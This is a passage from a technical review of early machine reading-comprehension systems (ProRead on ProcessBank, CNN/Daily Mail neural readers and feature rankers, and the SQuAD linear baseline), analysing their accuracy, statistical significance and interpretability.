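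Scaria, Berant and colleagues had tested this kind of joint choice a year earlier in *Learning Biological Processes with Global Constraints*, using the 148 textbook paragraphs with the triggers given. F1 for relations rose from 51.3 to 55.0. A much simpler rule, which links each event to the next one in the text and uses the classifier only to label the link, reached 54.3. Textbooks usually describe a process in order, which seems to account for most of the gain.

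### From a question to a path

The second half of ProRead consists of rules written by hand. For the water question they work as follows:

1. Match the words of the question and answers to the graph. "Splitting" matches "split", "transfer of ions" matches "transfer", and "light absorption" matches "absorbed".
2. Find the direction. The main verb, "lead to", is active and "what" is not its subject, so the path must start at "split". If the verb were "require", the path would have to end there.
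3. Choose a pattern for the path. The default is (ENABLE|SUPER)+, which means one or more edges, each labelled "enable" or "super". Verbs such as "prevent" and "inhibit" call for a pattern with a "prevent" edge in it.
4. Search the graph for a path that fits, once for each answer.

The search finds a matching path from "split" to "transfer" but not from "split" to "absorbed", because the edges from "split" and "absorbed" both point towards "transfer". ProRead answers "transfer of ions", with the matching path as its proof.

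If neither answer has a matching path, or both do, ProRead tries to refute one of them. It searches for a path again but ignores the direction of the edges. If the path runs backwards along an "enable" edge, ProRead rejects that answer and picks the other. The only route from "split" to "absorbed" goes forwards to "transfer" and then backwards to "absorbed", so ProRead could have rejected light absorption even if it had failed to match "transfer of ions" to the graph. A refutation is weaker than a proof because the graph may lack an edge that the paragraph supports, and it settles the question only because there are two options.

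When there is no refutation either, ProRead accepts any path between the two nodes, whatever its labels. Its last resort does not use the event graph. It picks the answer whose words are closest to those of the question, measured in steps through the grammatical structure of the sentences.

### Ten more correct answers out of 150

Berant and colleagues used 150 paragraphs with 435 questions for training and the other 50 paragraphs, with 150 questions, for testing. Their percentages imply the number of test questions of each type, given here in brackets:

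| System | Dependency (113) | Order (10) | True or false (27) | All (150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answer words in the paragraph | 47.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| Proximity in the text | 58.4 | 70.0 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Proximity in the grammar | 61.9 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 60.0 |
| ProRead | 68.1 | 80.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| ProRead's rules on hand-annotated graphs | 77.9 | 80.0 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

ProRead got 100 questions right and the best baseline 90, a gain of 6.7 points. The paper reports no significance test, but the totals allow a rough one. Both systems answered the same questions, so the evidence lies in the questions that only one of them got right. Let b be the number that only ProRead got right and c the number that only the baseline did. Then b − c = 10, and the standard error of the gain is

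√(b + c − (b − c)² / 150) / 150

The paper doesn't give b and c separately, and the result depends heavily on them. In the table, p is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two systems were equally good.

| b | c | 95% interval for the gain, in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.7 to 10.7 | 0.002 |
| 25 | 15 | −1.5 to 14.9 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 30 | −4.2 to 17.5 | 0.28 |

The last row shows the values expected if the two systems' successes on a question were independent. The real numbers are probably smaller, because ProRead falls back on this baseline for some questions. Still, the gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if b and c add up to 20 or less. The true uncertainty is also larger, because each paragraph has about three questions and one bad graph can spoil the answers to all of them. The gain is probably real, but a test of this size cannot establish it.

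Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that many other experiments in natural language processing also have too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting a real effect. In the middle row of the table, a true gain of 6.7 points would reach significance only about one time in three. Low power raises the risk of exaggerated findings too, because a small improvement reaches significance only when chance makes it look large.

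The result for hand-annotated graphs is much firmer. With these graphs, the same rules got 115 questions right, 25 more than the best baseline. Even if the rules and the baseline disagreed on as many questions as their totals allow, p would be only about 0.01, so a correct graph of events helps answer these questions.

### How far the graph explains the answer

When ProRead finds a matching path, that path faithfully explains how it chose the answer, because the rules used nothing else at that step. People can also use the path to trace errors to a stage of the system. Berant and colleagues examined 20 of ProRead's wrong answers and attributed 11 (55%) to mistakes in the predicted graph. Three came from matching words to the wrong node, and the other six came from gaps in the annotation, unresolved references and differences in wording. Because the sample is small, the true share of graph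 errors could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. ProRead answered 15 more questions correctly with hand-annotated graphs, which also suggests that the predicted graph was the main weakness.

The rules' own mistakes are easy to see in the query. One question asks for the result of gases being produced in the lysosome, and an answer is "engulfed pathogens are poisoned". Even with a correct graph, the rules matched this answer to the event "engulfed" instead of "poisoned".

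But a faithful path can still be wrong about the biology. Berant and colleagues compared the predicted graphs with the annotated ones:

| Part of the graph | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between events | 24.6 | 27.0 | 22.5 |
| Arguments | 38.3 | 43.4 | 34.4 |
| Triggers | 74.6 | 75.4 | 73.9 |

Almost three-quarters of the relations in ProRead's graphs were wrong. The average paragraph has about eight annotated relations, and at ProRead's recall it would find fewer than two of them. It still answered two-thirds of the questions correctly, partly because guessing gets half of them right and using proximity gets 60%.

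Some mistakes in the graph also don't prevent a correct answer. In a sentence containing "radioisotopes have long half-lives, allowing", the annotators marked "long half-lives" as an event, but ProRead marked "have" as the event and "long half-lives" as its argument. That was good enough to answer questions about this part of the paragraph. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee a correct path, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 100 correct answers had a correct path or how many came from the proximity fallback.

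The graph is readable, but it is much harder to find out why the model put a particular edge in it. ProRead's relation features include those of Scaria and colleagues, such as the pair of words, their parts of speech, the number of words and sentences between them, and the grammatical path that joins them. Other features record connecting words, which the researchers had sorted by hand into clusters, so that "because", "since" and "hence" count as one signal of causality. ProRead adds the context of both triggers, and for arguments it uses every conjunction of its features. Chen describes these as a large set of manual features. An edge results from many weights and sometimes, as in the invented example above, from a constraint that involves other events.

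*Learning Structures of Biological Processes with Joint Inference*, an early project by Chen and Zhang, one of whom later co-authored the ProcessBank paper, shows why relations were so hard to predict. Among all possible pairs of triggers in its training paragraphs, 114,716 were unrelated and only about 530 were related. The classifier learned to answer "no relation" almost every time and found just 3% of the real relations. Discarding unlikely triggers beforehand raised F1 for relations from 8 to about 27, close to ProRead's later result.

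ProRead's labels have fixed meanings, which is an advantage over many later systems with readable steps. People annotated the "enable" edges it learned from, and written rules determine how it uses them. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, studied networks made of small trained modules with names such as "find" and "filter". To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, one module should find the dogs and another should pick out the black ones. A network trained only on final answers gave the right answer in one such case, but its "find" module missed a dog because it had taken over part of the filtering. Training the modules on their own tasks made the intermediate results much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy. It is similarly uncertain whether the sentences a neural reader names as evidence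 are the ones it used.

### The cost of expert graphs

Three biologists annotated the 200 paragraphs; one drew each graph and another checked it. The average graph has 7.0 triggers, 11.3 arguments and 7.9 relations, for a total of more than 5,000 labelled items across all the graphs. In the earlier project by Scaria and colleagues, two trained biologists reached an agreement of 0.69 on 30 paragraphs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

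The need for expert-drawn graphs made ProRead hard to adapt. In *What Happened?*, Clark, Dalvi and Tandon (2018) tested it on new questions about processes, such as where sugar is produced in a plant. On questions with a single answer, its F1 was 33.9, against 62.2 for BiDAF, a neural reader. ProRead was at a disadvantage because its graphs don't represent location, so it answered most of the questions with a fallback. BiDAF also had further training on the new dataset, without which it scored only 17.5. But that training required only questions and answers, while retraining ProRead would have required experts to draw a complete graph for every new paragraph.

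On ProcessBank, a neural reader scored below two simpler methods. In *Question Answering as Global Reasoning over Semantic Abstractions*, Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2019) tested several systems on the dependency questions, using 293 for training and 109 for testing. BiDAF, trained on more than 100,000 SQuAD questions, scored 58.7%, and 61.3% after further training on small question sets that included ProcessBank. A method based on proximity in the grammar scored 61.9%. A search engine that looked for the best-matching sentence scored 63.8%, so balancing the answers had not made every kind of word matching ineffective.

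Khashabi and colleagues' own system, SemanticILP, scored 67.9%, close to ProRead's 68.1%. It also uses integer linear programming to find a graph that connects the question to an answer through the paragraph. But it builds its graphs with general-purpose language tools and needs no expert annotation of biological processes.

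## CNN/Daily Mail: a feature-based ranker and attention networks on the same questions

MCTest and ProcessBank together had about 3,200 questions, all written by people. In 2015, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Oxford generated about a million with a program, which was enough to train large neural networks. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, they reported that such networks easily beat methods based on linguistic analysis. A year later, three researchers at Stanford built a better feature-based system and a better network, ran both on the same questions, and examined by hand which kinds of question each one got right.

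### Questions made from news summaries

The CNN and Daily Mail websites summarize each article in a few bullet points, usually in new wording. Hermann and colleagues collected 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles and turned the bullet points into cloze questions by removing one name at a time, so each name gave one question. They dropped very long articles and any question whose answer didn't appear in the article. They used articles from March 2015 for development and those from April 2015 for testing.

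| | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 380,298 | 879,450 |
| Development questions | 3,924 | 64,835 |
| Test questions | 3,198 | 53,182 |
| Average length of a training article, in words and punctuation marks | 762 | 813 |
| Average number of different names in an article | 26 | 26 |

The questions cost almost nothing, since nobody had to write them. But nobody checked them either, so some had no findable answer.

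### Names replaced by markers

Some of these questions are easy to answer without the article. Hermann and colleagues give examples from Daily Mail headlines, including "Could Saccharin help beat X?" and "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?". A program that predicts a word only from the few words before it would fill in "cancer" each time, because the Daily Mail often writes about beating cancer.

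To prevent this, the researchers ran a coreference program and replaced all mentions of each person, place or thing with one marker, such as @entity6. They also shuffled the numbers each time a network received an example. The marker that stands for *Star Wars* in one article may stand for a footballer in the next, so associating a marker with particular topics doesn't help a network.

Hermann and colleagues concluded that scores on this data measure reading comprehension, but Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) were less sure in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. The markers show which phrases are names and which mentions belong together, which is part of what a reader would otherwise have to work out. Mistakes by the coreference program can also make a question's scoring unreliable. In one example from Hermann and colleagues, "Kate Middleton" and "The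 Duchess of Cambridge" received different markers. When asked who had a son with Prince William, their network chose one of her markers, and its answer was marked wrong because the expected answer was the other.

Researchers still use the idea. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on text in which placeholders replace most names, so that the models have to rely on the passage they are given. The name-finding program misses 10 to 13% of mentions, but without a passage the models still answer factual questions barely better than chance.

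### The Attentive Reader and its symbolic rivals

Hermann and colleagues compared their networks with a few simple rules. One rule picks the marker that occurs most often in the article, excluding any that appear in the question. It got 39.3% of the CNN test questions right.

A second method used frame semantics, which also supplied features for MCTest. A parser reduces each sentence to triples of a participant, a verb and another participant. The method then applies six rules for finding a match, from the strictest to the loosest. Under the first rule, "Kim loves Suse" can answer "X loves Suse". A later rule ignores the verb, so "Tom loves candy" can answer "X likes candy". If nothing matches, the last rule picks the most frequent name that is not in the question. This method scored 40.2%, less than a percentage point above the frequency rule alone. Hermann and colleagues explain that the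 parser missed many relations, especially in the clipped language of bullet points, and that most questions needed more than one sentence of the article.

The third method places the question's gap over each mention of a candidate in the article and adds up the distance from each question word to its nearest match, with a maximum penalty of 8 per word. It scored 50.9%. One question says that Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown, and the article says he is "good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". The distance method got this right, but the parser missed both the friendship and the management.

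The Attentive Reader runs one pair of LSTMs over the article and another over the question. This gives a vector y(t) for each position t in the article and a single vector u for the question. The network then computes

m(t) = tanh(W₁ y(t) + W₂ u)

s(t) = softmax over all t of w · m(t)

r = Σ s(t) y(t)

g = tanh(W₃ r + W₄ u)

The network learns the matrices W₁ to W₄ and the vector w. The first line combines each article vector with the question, the second turns the results into attention weights, and the third takes the weighted average of the article vectors. The last line combines this average with the question again. The network uses g to score every word in its vocabulary and returns the word with the highest score. The design doesn't restrict the answer to a marker, so the network has to learn from the examples to choose one.

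These are the accuracies on the test questions, in percent:

| System | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent name not in the question | 39.3 | 32.8 |
| Frame semantics | 40.2 | 35.5 |
| Word distance | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| Deep LSTM Reader (no attention) | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Attentive Reader with equal weights | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| Attentive Reader | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| Impatient Reader | 63.8 | 68.0 |

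The Impatient Reader recomputes its attention after each word of the question, which made little difference. But giving every position the same weight lowered the Attentive Reader's score on CNN by more than 23 points, to the level of the frequency rule. An equally weighted average over about 760 positions probably contains little information beyond which names occur often.

It is less clear that networks in general had beaten linguistic analysis. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* was accepted at NIPS, a machine learning conference, but one reviewer called its baselines weak and suggested training a model on the parser's output instead of applying fixed rules. Another found the attention heatmaps unhelpful and asked for an analysis of when the method works and when it fails. Hermann and colleagues agreed that stronger baselines were needed and left them to future work.

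### A ranker with eight groups of features

Chen and colleagues built such a baseline. Their entity-centric system describes each candidate name e by a list of features f(e). They state the aim as finding weights θ for which the right answer a outscores every other candidate in the article:

θ · f(a) > θ · f(e)

This is the formula of a linear classifier, but they trained a nonlinear system using LambdaMART, a ranking method based on boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of tests to the features and outputs a number. One tree might test whether the words beside the gap match those beside the candidate and, if they don't, whether the candidate occurs more than three times. Training adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and a candidate's score is the sum of all the trees' outputs. People chose every input, but no feature has a single weight,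 because its effect depends on the results of other tests in the same tree.

An article about a *Star Wars* novel illustrates the features. The question is "characters in X movies have gradually become more diverse", with quotation marks around the X. The right answer is @entity6, *Star Wars*, and @entity11 is the novel's title. The last column gives accuracy on the CNN development questions after Chen and colleagues removed a feature group and retrained. With all eight groups, accuracy was 67.1%.

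| Feature group | @entity6 | @entity11 | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the candidate occur in the article? | yes | yes | 67.1 |
| Does it occur in the question? | no | no | 67.0 |
| How often does it occur in the article? | 4 times | once | 63.7 |
| Where does it first occur? | position 22 | position 41 | 65.9 |
| Do the one or two words on either side match those beside the gap? | quotation marks match | quotation marks match | 60.5 |
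| How far are the question's content words from it, on average? | "movies" is 3 away | "movies" is 35 away | 65.4 |
| Does it share a sentence with a verb or another name from the question? | no | no | 66.0 |
| Does it have the same grammatical link to the same word as the gap? | no | no | 65.6 |

In this example, frequency and distance favour the right answer, and the matching words beside the gap don't separate the two candidates. Over the whole development set, though, the feature that matches those neighbouring words mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, or about 260 questions. The first feature, which checks whether a candidate appears in the article, could not have made any difference because every candidate comes from the article.

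The drop in accuracy when a feature is removed understates how useful some features are. Choosing the most frequent name that is not in the question is enough alone to answer 36.6% of the development questions correctly, yet removing frequency from the ranker lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. A frequent name also tends to appear early and close to more of the question's words, so other features make up for much of the loss. The grammatical feature, the only one that needs a full parse of every sentence, added 1.5 points. Syntax had contributed a similarly small amount on MCTest.

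The ranker scored 67.9% on the CNN test questions, ahead of every network in the earlier paper. On the Daily Mail questions it scored 68.3%, slightly below the Attentive Reader's 69.0%. So a feature-based system was about as good as the 2015 networks, and most of the networks' apparent advantage had come from being compared with weak baselines.

### A simpler attention network

Chen and colleagues also rebuilt the Attentive Reader with fewer parts. Their network starts from GloVe, a published set of word vectors, here with 100 numbers per word. In place of LSTMs it uses gated recurrent units, which work in a similar way but need less computation. One pair reads the article in both directions and yields a vector pᵢ for each word, and another pair yields a single vector q for the question. The rest takes three steps:

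αᵢ = softmax over all i of qᵀ W pᵢ

o = Σ αᵢ pᵢ

answer = the marker a in the article with the highest w(a) · o

The first line compares the question with each position in the article by a bilinear product. Suppose q is (1, 0) and pᵢ is (0, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 0. If the matrix W has a 2 in its first row and second column and zeros elsewhere, qᵀ W pᵢ is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. W therefore lets an entry of the question vector match a different entry of the article vector, and which entries are matched is learned in training. The second line takes the weighted average, as before. In the third, each marker has its own learned vector w(a), and the network returns the marker whose vector best matches the average. A later version of this reader returned spans from SQuAD passages.

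The design differs from the Attentive Reader in three ways. It has a new attention formula, it lacks the last tanh layer, and it chooses only among markers in the article. Accuracy on the test questions, in percent, was as follows:

| System | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2015 network by Hermann and colleagues | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| Entity-centric ranker | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| 2016 network, average of five training runs | 72.7 | 76.0 |
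| The same with renumbered markers | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| Five networks with renumbered markers, combined | 77.6 | 79.2 |

The single network outscored the ranker by 4.8 points on CNN and 7.7 points on the Daily Mail. The CNN gap is about 150 of 3,198 questions, too many to attribute to chance.

The reason the network did so much better than the Attentive Reader, which it closely resembles, is less clear. Chen and colleagues thought that only the new attention formula mattered, but they published no separate scores for the three changes. In their conference slides, they asked, with a smiley, whether they had simply tuned the settings better. *Iterative Alternating Neural Attention for Machine Reading* (2016), which presents a rival network, points to the Stanford reader's ready-made word vectors and restriction to candidate answers as two other possible advantages.

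With renumbering, the first name in the article and question becomes @entity1, the second @entity2, and so on. This added 0.9 points on CNN. Chen and colleagues give no reason beyond the arbitrariness of the original numbers, but two others are likely. A low number now shows that a name appears early, which was also one of the ranker's features. And because an average article has 26 names, most training examples now use the same few dozen markers, so the network trains on each one more often.

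### One hundred questions sorted by hand

Chen and colleagues then drew 100 questions at random from the CNN development set and sorted them into six categories. A question that fitted more than one went into the earliest on the list:

- **Exact match.** The words around the gap also stand around the answer in the article. One question has "is leaning toward X", and the article has "is leaning toward @entity60".
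- **Paraphrasing.** Exactly one sentence of the article expresses the question in other words. The question says that X understands why @entity0 won't play at his tournament. In the article, @entity3 says that @entity0 called to tell him he wouldn't be playing.
- **Partial clue.** No sentence fully matches, but some overlap points to the answer. The question mentions a television film based on a book by @entity2, and the article quotes @entity2 saying that his @entity11 "is not a religious book".
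- **Multiple sentences.** The answer requires combining sentences. One sentence introduces a singer by name, and the next describes "his" duet.
- **Coreference errors.** The program that assigned the markers made a mistake that matters. In one case, the question and the article used different markers for the same group, whose show a rapper had cancelled.
- **Ambiguous or very hard.** The researchers thought that people could not confidently find the answer. One question asks whose plane crashed because of pilot error and snow, and the article names several people on board.

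The last two columns give the number of questions that each system answered correctly.

| Category | Questions | Ranker | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrasing | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference errors | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

Nearly all of the network's advantage comes from paraphrases, where it missed two questions and the ranker missed nine, and partial clues, where it got three more right. Chen and colleagues conclude that neural networks are better at matching meanings when the wording differs. The sample is small but supports this conclusion reasonably well. If the systems were equally good at paraphrases, a gap at least this large would arise by chance between 2% and 7% of the time, depending on how many paraphrases both missed.

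None of the ranker's eight feature groups compares words by meaning. The 29-feature system for MCTest had used word vectors for this, and a similar feature might have closed part of the gap. The result therefore does not show that feature-based systems in general are poor at paraphrases.

The analysis also contradicts the earlier view that most questions need several sentences. Only two of the 100 did, while 73 fell into the first three categories, where a single sentence is usually enough. Results from a network by Hill and colleagues, in *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015), had already suggested this. The network looks at only five words around each candidate and five around the gap and ignores the rest of the question, yet it scored 66.8% on the CNN test questions. The behaviour of the network in *Iterative Alternating Neural Attention for Machine Reading* had also suggested it. That network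 can shift its attention over the question and the article at each of eight steps, but its attention to the question stayed mostly on or near the gap.

### The estimated ceiling

If the 25 questions in the last two categories have no findable answer, a system can't score much above 75% except by lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues therefore thought their network was already close to the best possible result and that more sophisticated methods could improve little on it with this data. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) cites their analysis and suggests that its combined networks may also be near the maximum. By August 2016, seven other groups had reported accuracies between 69.5% and 74.4% on CNN with single networks, which seemed consistent with such a limit.

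The estimate was slightly too low, since *Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports 78.6% for a single network. This is not surprising, because finding 25 "unanswerable" questions in a sample of 100 is compatible with a share of about 18% to 34% of all questions. Systems also get some of these questions right. The 2016 network answered 4 of the 25 correctly, and the ranker answered 6. A system that did equally well on them and answered every other question correctly would score 79% to 81%.

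Some of the hardest questions may also have been answerable. The eight-step network did no better than the Stanford reader on paraphrases, with 39 of 41 correct, but it got five of the 17 ambiguous or very hard questions right, while the Stanford reader got one. The network's designers suggest that repeated attention helps with difficult cases. With so few questions, the difference could also be luck, especially where an article has only two plausible names.

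### How the network gets from question to answer

The hand analysis sorts questions by what a person would need to answer them. It shows that the network usually succeeds when one sentence restates the question, but it doesn't show how the network computes the answer. Reading the parameters one by one is impractical because the word vectors alone contain 5 million numbers, 100 for each of 50,000 words.

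Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016) later explained the last of the Stanford reader's three steps in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*. They proposed that the vector at each position combines what the text says there with which marker it says it about. To test this, they multiplied each marker's learned vector w(a) with the article vectors. On the CNN test set, the product averaged 10.7 at positions where that marker stood and −0.6 everywhere else. One word to either side of the marker, it was about 2.3.

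The third step therefore amounts to adding up attention. Suppose two mentions of @entity3 have attention weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and one mention of @entity23 has 0.3. The score of @entity3 is then about 0.7 × 10.7 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 7.3, and the score of @entity23 is about 0.3 × 10.7 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 2.8. The network returns the marker with the most total attention. The Stanford reader learned this behaviour in training, whereas the Attention Sum Reader does it by design, leaving out the learned marker vectors and adding the weights at each candidate's positions.

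The question vector also fits the proposal. It was almost unrelated to the marker vectors (average cosine −0.03, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction) but somewhat similar to the article vectors at markers (0.22). It therefore seems to represent what the missing entity did rather than any particular name.

The markers make this arrangement much easier to learn. Wang and colleagues got only 45.8% accuracy from the Stanford reader on Who-did-What, a set of news questions that keeps the names. When they replaced the names with markers and retrained the reader, accuracy rose to 64.5%. So part of the reader's apparent skill on CNN depended on the coreference program's work.

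The network had also not learned everything useful that people could add by hand. Wang and colleagues gave it four features for each word, similar to the ranker's: whether the word occurs in the question, how often it occurs in the article, where it first occurs, and whether its neighbours match those of the gap. Accuracy on Who-did-What rose from 64.5% to 69.2%, though perhaps 2 points of that came from a better method of spotting names. *Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that connecting all mentions of the same marker inside a simple reader raised its accuracy on CNN from 70.4% to 72.9%, although the links contain nothing that the markers don't already show.

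None of this explains why the attention falls on the right name. To answer the question about the tournament, the network has to give @entity3 a high weight because "he wouldn't be playing here" resembles "won't play at his tournament". That resemblance depends on the word vectors, the recurrent units and the matrix W together, and the averages Wang and colleagues report don't show how much each contributes.

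*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) makes some progress on a similar problem in much larger language models. It traces which components a model uses when it takes an answer from a passage and which it uses when it answers from memory. When the answer comes from the passage, a few attention heads (separate attention calculations within one layer) concentrate on the words of the answer. Increasing their attention to those words, while replacing the output of some memory components with an average, can make a model answer from the passage instead of from memory. Because this intervention changes the answer, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. It identifies the components that copy the answer, but it doesn't explain how a model recognises that a differently worded sentence contains the answer.

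## SQuAD in 2016: a linear model with 180 million features

A program generated the CNN/Daily Mail questions, and a quarter of the sample that Chen, Bolton and Manning checked had faulty markers or no clear answer. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid people to write more than 100,000 questions. They also built a first model for it, a linear classifier with 180 million features. Its scores are weighted sums, like those in the three-feature example about "gravity" and "graupel", where it was easy to see why one answer scored highest. We can therefore use the model to examine how easy such sums are to interpret with millions of features instead of three.

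### Questions written beside the passage

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly selected 536 of the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a link-based measure of importance. Discarding images, tables and paragraphs under 500 characters left 23,215 paragraphs. They assigned whole articles to the training (80%), development (10%) and test (10%) sets, so no test question is about an article in the training set.

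Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $9 an hour and had about four minutes for each paragraph. They wrote up to five questions and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. This produced 107,785 questions, about 40 times as many as MCTest. At least two more workers then answered each development and test question.

People who write questions with the passage in front of them tend to reuse its words. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to prevent this by disabling copy and paste and displaying a reminder to use different wording beside every paragraph, but this only partly worked. For example, the question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" repeats most of the passage's sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak".

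The researchers also labelled 192 development questions by hand. In 33.3%, the main link between the question and the answer's sentence was a synonym, and in 9.1% it required general knowledge, so at least 57.6% needed neither. Differences in sentence structure were more common, at 64.1%. Only 13.6% of the questions required several sentences, and Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, found 8.9% in a sample of the same size.

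Another dataset, NewsQA, avoided the problem by showing its question writers only a summary of each article. As a result, 9.5% of the questions had no answer in the article, according to *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang also point out that because every SQuAD question is supposed to have an answer in the passage, a system can pick the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it.

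### Human scores of 86.8 and 91.2

Papers give two human F1 scores for SQuAD, 86.8 and 91.2. Both come from treating one worker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references, but they belong to different versions of the data. The 86.8 is for the test set of version 1.0, which Rajpurkar and colleagues used for all their experiments. The 91.2 is for version 1.1 and is the one on Stanford's public leaderboard. Chen compares the linear model's 51.0 with 91.2, which mixes the two versions.

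Data cleaning probably explains most of the increase. Miller and colleagues, who worked with the original code, report that version 1.1 corrected the spacing of answers, removed malformed ones, and dropped articles that then had fewer than two questions per paragraph on average. In version 1.0, the human F1 was 90.5 on the development set but 86.8 on the test set, a surprisingly large gap between two random selections of articles with about 10,000 questions each. The later test score of 91.2 is close to the development score, so the original test set may have contained more faulty answers.

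Even 91.2 is probably too low, as Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang acknowledge, because it measures a single worker per question. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) agree in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* and add that modest pay may have lowered the workers' scores. Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 development questions themselves and averaged an F1 of 95.1. Each participant had first practised on 500 training questions and compared the results with the official answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes.

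The date when machines appear to overtake people shifts by more than two years depending on which human score is used. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses a human score of 91.2 and gives the date as September 2018. The other dates below follow from the leaderboard, whose systems all ran on the version 1.1 test set.

| Human F1 | People and data | First system with a higher F1 |
|---|---|---|
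| 86.8 | One worker per question, version 1.0 test set | November 2017 |
| 91.2 | One worker per question, version 1.1 test set | September 2018 |
| 95.1 | Researchers after practice, version 1.1 development set | April 2020 |

### Candidates and features

The linear model considers only spans that are constituents, groups of words that form a grammatical unit, such as "a cloud" or "within a cloud". A parser identifies the constituents in each sentence. The sentence about gravity has 17 words and therefore 153 possible spans, but a parse of it can contain at most 33 different constituents. This makes the choice much easier, but only 77.3% of the correct answers in the development set are constituents, and the model can never return the others exactly. When a training answer is not a constituent, the model learns to pick the shortest constituent that contains it.

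Some features begin as quantities, such as the number of words in the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues split each quantity into ten buckets, each with its own weight, so the model can favour answers of medium length over shorter and longer ones. A single weight for length could only favour longer answers or shorter ones. After this step, each feature is either present or absent, and a candidate's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. Logistic regression turns the scores of all candidates in the passage into probabilities with softmax, the same function that produces attention weights. Training adjusts the feature weights to make the correct answers more probable.

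For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the relevant sentence of the passage begins "In meteorology, precipitation is any product" and ends "atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The paper gives the features of the right answer, "gravity". The last column applies the same definitions to "meteorology", a wrong answer from the same sentence. Rarity means TF-IDF, which is high for words frequent in one text but rare in others.

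| Feature group | "gravity" | "meteorology" |
|---|---|---|
| Total rarity of words shared with the question, to the left of the answer | 7.9 to 10.7 | lowest bucket |
| The same for pairs of neighbouring words | 0 to 2.7 | 0 to 2.7 |
| Do the question and the sentence have the same grammatical root? | no | no |
| Number of words in the answer, and to its left | 1 to 2; 15 to 19 | 1 to 2; lowest bucket |
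| Rarity of the answer's own words | 5.2 to 6.9 | depends on the word |
| Type of constituent, with the question word | noun phrase, "what" | noun phrase, "what" |
| Parts of speech, with the question word | noun, "what" | noun, "what" |
| Word pairs from the question and the answer or its surroundings | "cause" and "under"; "fall" and "gravity" | "cause" and "in"; "fall" and "meteorology" |
| Grammatical path from a shared word to the answer | one link, from "falls" to "gravity" | several links, through the main clause |

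Several feature groups also have versions for the text to the right of the answer, inside it or in the whole sentence. Features that both candidates share add the same amount to both scores, so they cannot affect the choice between them. The features that differ are mostly those for position, word pairs and paths.

To a person, "under" suggests a cause here and "in" a field of study. The model can learn a positive weight for "under" beside an answer when the question contains "cause", without having either concept. A path feature can also include the route through the question, here from "what" to "causes" to "fall". Including the route makes the feature more specific, so fewer training questions share it.

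### The right sentence but the wrong words

The results on the version 1.0 test set were as follows:

| System | Exact match (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Sliding window with distance | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| One worker | 77.0 | 86.8 |

The sliding window rule from MCTest first picks the sentences that share the most words with the question, but it has little basis for choosing among the phrases inside them. The linear model more than doubled the rule's F1, though finding the exact words was still harder than finding the right sentence. The model chose a constituent from the right sentence for 79.3% of questions, and its exact match was about 40%, so even with the right sentence it found the exact answer only about half the time.

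The linear model's accuracy depended heavily on the type of answer. On the development set, its F1 was 72.1 for dates and 31.2 for verb phrases such as "returned to Earth". People scored 93.9 and 82.4 on the same types. A paragraph usually has few dates, and most are easy to recognise by form alone. It has many more candidate verb phrases, and their boundaries are less obvious.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also measured how much the question's grammar differs from that of the sentence with the answer. They started from a word that occurs in both, such as "Wittenberg" in the question about Luther. In the question, "Wittenberg" is linked to "went", whose subject is "who". In the sentence, it is linked to "thronged", whose subject is the answer, "students". The paths from "Wittenberg" to "who" and from "Wittenberg" to "students" have the same kinds of links, so the distance between them is 0. When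 the paths differ, the distance is the number of links that must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other. If the question and sentence share several words, the lowest distance is used.

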